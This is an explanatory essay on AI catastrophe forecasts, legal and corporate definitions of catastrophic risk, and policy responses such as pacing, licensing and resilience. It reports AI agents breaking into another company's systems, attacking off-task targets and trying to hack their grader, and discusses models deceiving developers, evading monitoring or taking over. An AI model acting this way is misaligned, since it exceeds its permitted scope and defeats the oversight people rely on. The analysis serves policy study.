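| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, so they attributed most of the danger in that case to AI. All these figures include catastrophes that humanity survives. They cannot be used to tell whether experts have become more or less worried since the tournament, because the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 came from different people and did not assume a particular speed of progress.

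To turn the conditional forecasts into a single probability, we would need to know how likely each scenario is. If only these two were possible, and equally likely, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would be

(0.5 × 2%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 6%.

Earlier results from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) do not give a probability for the rapid scenario. In 2025 FRI reported that experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. According to a comment on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality, and FRI corrected its report after critics noticed. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario might still think it had almost no chance of being the most popular choice.

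The 2026 survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and superforecasters gave it 70%. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about extinction. Some panellists thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

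### Who answers, and in what format

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took its 2023 survey, so people worried about AI could be overrepresented. AI Impacts gives good reasons to think this did not produce the 5% median. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. However, many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject.

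Self-selected audiences can give very different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people attending an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' median. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and was asked more than two years later, but much of the difference is probably explained by who chose to attend.

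The experts in FRI's tournament were not a random sample either. According to figures from its report, cited in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. Half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. News reports often leave out which group gave an estimate. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* states that the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. That was the AI experts' figure, about eight times the superforecasters'.

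The answer format can matter even more. In a separate FRI survey of the public, college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk of 5%. Others saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) puts the difference at a factor of 750,000.

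AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents made such large errors. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would probably choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. An FRI employee also expects the effect to be smaller among people who already have views on AI or are used to probabilities. Both points are reasonable, but even a much smaller effect could be large. If a different format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 100, a median of 5% would become 0.05%. Until someone tests experts with both formats, their estimates of very rare events deserve less confidence than their precision implies.

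### Whether a good record helps

The usual way to judge a forecaster is to compare many predictions with what happened. This works for rain but not for extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction, and survival says little about who was right. Suppose someone thinks the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the true risk by 2100. If humanity reaches 2100, the probability that the superforecasters were right becomes

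0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%.

Waiting until the end of the century would hardly settle the matter.

FRI tried to get around this by rewarding people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave median estimates of 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction by 2100. People who are good at predicting others' views may also have good judgement about the future, but that is unproven for dates so far away. Superforecasters scored better mainly because they predicted one another better, which may only mean that they knew one another's opinions.

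The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on the tournament's short-term questions that have been resolved. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI Impacts' respondents also underestimated AI. In 2023 they expected it to take another 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals, but it took about three.

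Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who made predictions about 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. They were forecasting only a year ahead, which is much easier than forecasting to 2100.

Experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. FRI also found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The experts' better results on AI progress are therefore a weak reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk.

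The superforecasters' errors about AI progress are still a reason to revise their estimates upwards, since their forecasts of extinction rose more than fourfold when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. But the errors are much less informative about how many people would survive an AI catastrophe, because a forecaster can misjudge when AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right about how hard it is to kill everyone on a remote island.

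## Which outcomes laws and company safety rules cover

In the forecasting tournament, an AI disaster counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity. Under California's main law on advanced AI, a risk of seriously injuring as few as 51 people can be "catastrophic", though the definition also includes disasters that kill billions. Because the thresholds differ, a company's assessment of catastrophic risk under that law is not comparable with the forecasters' percentages.

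### The state laws

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to "frontier" models, whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

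- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, information already publicly accessible from other sources, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

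In July 2025, California's bill covered only risks to more than 100 people and would have required companies to undergo audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has a lower threshold but no audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. A lower threshold therefore does not make a law stricter if legislators also remove requirements on companies.

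An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act concerned "critical harm" to 100 or more people, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, uses California's definition. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage, so a repeat of the 2010 Flash Crash would not qualify on share losses alone. Illinois adopted a nearly identical definition in SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

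In California and New York, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

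### Europe and the federal government

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a number of deaths. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", as quoted by Emergo by UL. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* calls this definition vague and finds two possible readings, which raise different problems about where a risk originates and how far it affects the EU market.

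A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, makes the definition more concrete. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

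The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is the only one of these laws that defines a risk by human extinction. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* quotes its definition of existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This definition is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's because it excludes a permanent dystopia in which people survive. The Act separately defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm civilisation or set it back worldwide. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of the risks, but it does not regulate AI companies.

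### Company frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's own approach, covers "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI has designated the first document as its framework under SB 53, so that is the one California can hold it to.

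Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in August OpenAI announced a rewrite of the second document because the old version no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI still used the existing threshold in September, when it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Those figures are nearly the same as the ones in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Later versions of Anthropic's policy have relied mainly on descriptions of what a model can do, such as significantly helping people with a basic technical education to make a biological weapon.

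Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation and extended the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down.

The table compares each minimum with 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. It takes "thousands" to mean between 1,000 and 10,000.

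| Rule | People | Money | 10% of humanity is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 16 million |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 16 million |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | 16 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 80,000 to 800,000 |
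| Anthropic, first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Thousands dead | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 80,000 to 800,000 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | No number | No number | – |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No number | No number | – |
| US Act of 2022, "global catastrophic risk" | No number | No number | – |
| US Act of 2022, "existential risk" | Everyone | – | 0.1 (extinction is ten times larger) |

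The difference is slightly larger than a factor of 16 million, because the state laws count serious injuries as well as deaths. The gap in money is smaller. Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion is 10,000 times California's $1 billion.

### Why rule-makers set the bar low

A regulator has to be able to prove that a company broke the rules. In New York, the attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, not reporting an incident or breaking its own framework, and can prove most of these from records before anyone dies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that the catastrophic risk standard turns abstract debates about safety into a duty of care that courts can evaluate. Courts have experience with disasters on the scale of California's threshold, but not with one that killed 800 million people. The 1995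 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured many more, and a similar attack carried out with expert-level help from an AI model would probably meet the threshold.

Harm on this scale is also small enough to compensate. For comparison, American nuclear power stations' own insurance and an industry-wide pool together cover roughly $16 billion for an accident. At roughly $10 million per death, the value used in US cost-benefit analysis, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would cause a loss of about $8,000 trillion, more than sixty times the world's annual output. That is more than any insurer could pay or any court could collect. Insurance is a weaker explanation for these laws, however, because neither California nor New York requires developers to insure against a catastrophe, and the RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue.

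Rule-makers also want to act before harm happens, so company frameworks test what a model can do. OpenAI could rate Astra "Critical", for example, without waiting for a real attack. After early evidence that Astra might reach this level, OpenAI paused some of its training and made new monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models. The monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing required.

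Capability tests protect people only if the company correctly judges what the model can do. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated its capabilities.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that regulate too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by requiring companies to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. A low threshold of harm suits that purpose, because companies would have hardly any incidents to report under a law that covered only disasters killing millions.

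### What the definitions leave out

The phrase "a single incident" in SB 53's definition excludes most of the slow damage that Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes. Fake videos, mass unemployment and weaker courts could together make a society fragile without any one event that harms 50 people. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report that preceded the law named systemic effects, including job displacement and large volumes of synthetic online content, as one of three types of risk. Legislators left these effects out of the definition.

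The EU's definition of systemic risk can cover harm to society regardless of how many people die. But the risk must be specific to the most capable models, which is hard to show when thousands of ordinary systems each cause a small part of the harm.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation suggests that legal definitions affect what companies assess. In April 2025 the company stopped covering political persuasion in its Preparedness Framework and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead, according to Fortune (2025). Its newer legal framework includes harmful manipulation, presumably because the European code requires it. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation in that framework as exploratory and has no tiers for it like those it uses for cyber attacks and weapons.

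Slow harms also fit poorly with OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to prioritize. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five: a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A gradual loss of trust in courts and elections might be severe and irreversible, but nobody can reliably measure how much of it a particular model would cause.

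Under SB 53, a model that might evade its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could harm more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A company must report a loss of control only if it causes death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion of property damage. Even without such harm, a company must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

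The Hugging Face break-in, in which a model got into another company's systems during testing, deserves a regulator's attention. But if nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion, SB 53 would require a report only if the model had deceived OpenAI in the way the exception describes. Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

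The European code treats loss of control as a risk in itself, so it does not have this gap. OpenAI's legal framework similarly describes loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not anyone is hurt.

Permanent disempowerment could fall outside all these rules if people gave up control willingly. If every AI system obeyed its owner, no model would evade control or commit a crime, even if the owners and everyone else gradually lost the ability to take back the decisions they had handed over. A dictatorship that used AI to rule permanently might also fall outside California's law, because the law excludes lawful federal activity and a regime that controlled the legislature could make most of its actions lawful. The same exclusion applies to lawful military use, so the law does little about AI-driven war.

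Accidents are a more surprising omission. Suppose AI agents that run an electricity grid make a series of mistakes, and thousands of people die in the resulting blackout. The accident seems to fall outside the definition, because the agents have not helped anyone make a weapon, attacked a computer or evaded control, and killing people by mistake is not murder.

Some models are outside the state laws altogether. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models used too little computing power in training to count as frontier models, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. California's Department of Technology must review the computing threshold every year, starting with a report due by January 2027.

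### Whether rules against smaller disasters also prevent extinction

The argument that they do is that large disasters often begin like small ones. Someone who wants to make a virus that kills a hundred people may need much the same help from an AI model as someone who hopes to kill billions, so a company that refuses to give that help makes both less likely. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three-stage formula, the refusal lowers c, the chance that a catastrophe starts, and reduces the risk of extinction in the same proportion if nothing else changes.

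Some of the duties also directly address loss of control. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and their frameworks must address models that circumvent oversight. Many people who fear extinction expect a dangerous system to cause trouble first inside the company that built it, in which case rules that covered only released products would apply too late. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

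On the other hand, a single low threshold gives companies no reason to prioritize preventing the worst outcomes. Suppose a company can afford only one of two precautions (the figures are invented). The first cuts the chance of an accident that kills 100 people from 10% to 5%. The second cuts the chance of human extinction from 1% to 0.5%. The first prevents ten times as many events that the law counts as catastrophes, on average, but it saves an expected 5 lives, while the second saves an expected 40 million. The company could choose the first and still comply with the law.

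The tests may also fail on the most dangerous systems. In the highest loss-of-control tier of OpenAI's legal framework, monitoring a model "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control", so a model that reached this tier might be able to hide that it had. An attacker's request for help with a pathogen is much easier to recognise, because the attacker has to tell the model what they want. OpenAI says its loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

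Enforcement is weak for either purpose. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Companies may also loosen their own safety standards because of competition. Fortune reports that OpenAI's 2025 revision of its standard left open whether it would release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

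These weaknesses matter more as the possible harm grows. If a company breaks its framework and 60 people die, investigators can find out why, the state can fine the company, and legislators can close the gap. Nobody could do this after extinction, so a law that relies on people learning from incidents can reduce that risk only if survivable incidents come first and resemble the one that would cause extinction. It is reasonable to expect this of biological attacks by people, because earlier attempts would probably leave evidence. It is much less certain for a misaligned AI that had reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped.

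## Which policies each outcome favours

People who fear different outcomes want different policies, mostly because they disagree about whether humanity could correct its mistakes afterwards. People who survive a disaster can, but after an AI takeover they could do so only if the AI let them, and after extinction nobody would be left to do it.

### Halting development

Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect extinction, want a treaty that stops work towards superintelligence everywhere. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they propose gathering the most powerful AI chips in places that international inspectors can monitor. They suggest making it illegal to run more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also ban research into more efficient AI, since better methods would let people build a dangerous system with fewer chips. If a country built a large data centre outside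 the treaty, they think other countries should be prepared to destroy it.

Few dangers would justify bombing a data centre. The case for it depends on the view that developers must get a sufficiently strong system right on the first try, because then a single treaty violation could be fatal. Someone who expects a bad first attempt to kill a few thousand people would probably prefer ordinary safety rules, since a war over a data centre could easily kill more.

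The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It mentions economic obsolescence, disempowerment and lost freedoms as well as extinction, so people could sign it for different reasons. The ban would do less about some of these than others, because AI well short of superintelligence could replace most workers and officials, and people could gradually lose their influence while the ban held.

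Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that slowing from 90 to 50 km/h isn't enough and that the driver has to stop. Stopping is good advice near a canyon, but slowing down would be sensible if the worst hazard were a shallow ditch.

A halt would also have drawbacks. People would go without medicines that more capable AI might have found, inspections could leak commercial and military secrets, and the inspectors' powers could be abused. Butterick (2026), a lawyer, expects an AI catastrophe to come from failed alignment, not from a malevolent machine. In *Big AI to humanity*, he makes the more practical objection that science-fiction scenarios "don't illuminate paths to realistic policy change". A limit on chips is at least specific enough to write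 into a treaty, but it is far less clear whether rival governments would sign it and keep to it.

### Testing, licensing and liability

If humanity would survive the feared disaster, occasional policy failures are tolerable. Developers can test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards against misuse. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked attempts to use its models for cyber attacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Some attempts will get through, and companies can learn from them to improve the safeguards.

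A licensing system would go further than the transparency rules in California and New York, because a developer would also need permission to train or release a powerful model. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed adding to those states' rules by requiring companies to regularly publish reports on their overall risk and engage independent evaluators. A government would learn more about a dangerous model this way, but it could keep the model off the market only if it had the power to refuse permission.

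Liability deters a company by making it pay for the harm it causes, but the deterrent stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At $10 million per death, 200,000 deaths would bankrupt a company worth $2 trillion. A disaster that killed a billion people would cost its shareholders no more than that, so liability gives them no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

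Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulation as well as liability, and thinks it should still be possible to sue companies that obey the regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on this but criticises much of the rest of Amodei's programme.

### Resilience and institutional reform

Whether a shock causes societal collapse depends as much on the society as on the shock, so the most direct remedy is to make the society more resilient. Water companies could keep pumps that staff can run by hand. Electricity companies could use different AI models, so that one flaw would not stop all of them, and cities could store food. None of these measures requires predicting which AI system will fail or who will misuse it.

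Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning models and restricting access to them will not be enough. They also want to reform institutions, which keep society stable but often adapt slowly. For example, clinical trials can take years, which limits how much AI can speed up medicine, so they ask how regulators could make drug testing faster. In a pandemic, faster testing might save more lives than a better safeguard on any one model.

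Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, that small harms can add up to a collapse, would widen the programme further. Policymakers and researchers usually treat existential risks separately from social ones such as surveillance and disinformation. If the hypothesis is right, privacy law and support for the unemployed also reduce existential risk, though how much depends on whether the harms reinforce one another.

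Resilience is a weaker defence against a superintelligence that is trying to kill people, since it could anticipate their preparations. Kapoor and colleagues think that AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics overlook how much human institutions slow AI's effects. They say those critics focus on slowing improvements in AI as the main way to keep society safe. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They think this has happened in the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

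Much of this dispute is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build still better AI. If that process is fast, society may have no time to adapt. In the first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, AI agents tried to conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers they produced. This is good evidence that those agents could not replace a research team, but weaker evidence that AI isn't speeding up research, because an agent that cannot write an acceptable paper alone may still save researchers months of programming. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

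### Two policies compared

Suppose that a government can afford only one of two policies. Policy A cuts the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and policy B cuts the chance of a catastrophe that kills one billion people by 2 points. These numbers are invented. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

A: 0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

B: 0.02 × 1 billion = 20 million.

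B saves more than twice as many of the people alive today. But if the government cares only about avoiding extinction, the better policy depends on q, the chance that the billion-death catastrophe eventually leads to extinction, perhaps because the survivors cannot feed themselves. B reduces the chance of extinction by 2q percentage points and A reduces it by 0.1 percentage points, so B is better only if q is above 5%.

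| What the government counts | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present lives, if the catastrophe never leads to extinction | 8.2 million saved | 20 million saved | B |
| Only extinction, if q is 1% | 0.1 points | 0.02 points | A |
| Only extinction, if q is 5% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | Equal |
| Only extinction, if q is 10% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | B |

Someone who also counts future generations would choose A if q were zero and extinction would prevent more than about 11.8 billion future lives.

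The 2022 forecasting tournament gives a rough idea of q. The superforecasters' median answers implied that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes and 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. A q of 2% would favour policy A, while 18% would favour policy B. But the AI figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it includes cases in which an AI deliberately kills everyone. Policy B is about a disaster that stops at a billion deaths, whose survivors would have much better prospects.

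A government would also have to consider how sure it was of the two reductions. It could test parts of policy B, such as whether a vaccine factory can increase production quickly, but it would have more trouble showing that a treaty had reduced the chance of extinction from, say, 3% to 2.9%.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that transparency laws and chip export controls were "not enough", but had felt like all that was possible. By September he wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and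 tried to hack the system grading them.

The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He expects the possible damage to keep growing after that unless safeguards improve.

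His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
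- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei stresses that "pacing" does not mean halting. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when studying models for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyber attacks, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This argument assumes that lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones, which MIRI doubts.

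In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing in general. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the tests would be mandatory, and that government agencies or organisations they license would carry them out. The law would also block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Testing and auditing would be useful even if the worst danger were a survivable cyber attack. The speed limit makes most sense for someone who fears that people will lose control of AI.

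Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says this waiting period could grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

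Häggström supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models could come between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous superintelligence. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly a year to a year and a half, which is about what Amodei says researchers need. These totals are probably too high, because staff could keep using older models to improve AI during each wait. Anthropic's voluntary limit is therefore best seen as a trial of the rule, since by itself it would add very little time.

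Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate for superintelligence, and that the company's race to build it pushes others to race too. Amodei replies to such critics that a company can lead on safety and bring its competitors along. He considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei and Häggström therefore disagree about which danger is greater as well as about how much time is enough. Häggström fears what superintelligence would do no matter who built it, while Amodei also fears who might control it.

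In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was already winning the race. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader. This is a good reason for governments to set the pace, and Amodei does ask for legislation, but it is a weaker argument against slowing down. The heads of two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favourably to the September plan, and support among AI workers began earlier. In July, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories to a public statement by employees of leading AI companies in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 1,134 entries, including anonymous ones.

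### What the US government did

In 2026, the US government adopted something close to licensing for advanced AI models without calling it that. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. By its terms, the order created no licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) explains why the practice looked like licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

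Both cases show that the government can stop or restrict a release within days, which would be useful whichever outcome it feared. Under an ordinary licensing system, companies would also know what standard they have to meet and how to appeal. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November officials would not disclose details of the framework. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the tests looked for misuse, loss of control or something else.

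On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. But on 29 September he and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

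In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His position had shifted somewhat since September, but he still did not support mandatory testing. Voluntary audits may be enough to catch careless mistakes at companies that want to avoid them. Someone who fears extinction would worry most about the one company that ignored the accord, which contains no penalty for doing so.

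### Measures that help against several outcomes

Some measures reduce several risks at once, so governments can adopt them before settling which outcome is most likely. Embedded evaluators could discover that a model helps people make weapons or that it deceives its developers. Better security would make it harder for criminals to steal a model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Stocks of protective masks and early detection of epidemics would help whether a virus came from nature, a terrorist or an AI. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could stop either country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

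Keeping the ability to run essential services without AI may be the most widely useful policy. It would keep water and electricity flowing after a cyber attack or software failure, and make a temporary breakdown less likely to become a collapse. It would also make officials more willing to switch off a dangerous system while they still could.

### Where the remedies conflict

*Central control.* A treaty limiting computing power would need inspectors with access to data centres in every country and an authority to punish violations. Such a treaty could prevent a misaligned superintelligence, but a government that captured the inspectorate might use it to disarm its rivals and keep the best AI for itself. If policy A in the earlier example relied on such an authority, and the authority raised the chance of a permanent world dictatorship by 0.1 percentage points, A would still reduce the chance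 of extinction but not the total chance of existential catastrophe.

The design of the authority could lower this risk. A Toda Peace Institute essay, *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, objects that Amodei's second step relies on too few countries. It proposes a United Nations process on verifying advanced AI, and a body that has legitimacy beyond any one coalition and the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. Wider membership would make it harder for one country to take over the inspections, but it might slow decisions and let rivals block inspections of their own laboratories.

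Restricting who can have powerful models creates a similar problem on a smaller scale. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI to electricity and the internet, argues that such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure. But a terrorist can't misuse a model that nobody outside its developer can obtain. Whether to restrict a model should depend on what it can do. There is a strong case for restricting one that can help design a pandemic virus, but no obvious case for restricting one that only writes hospital discharge letters.

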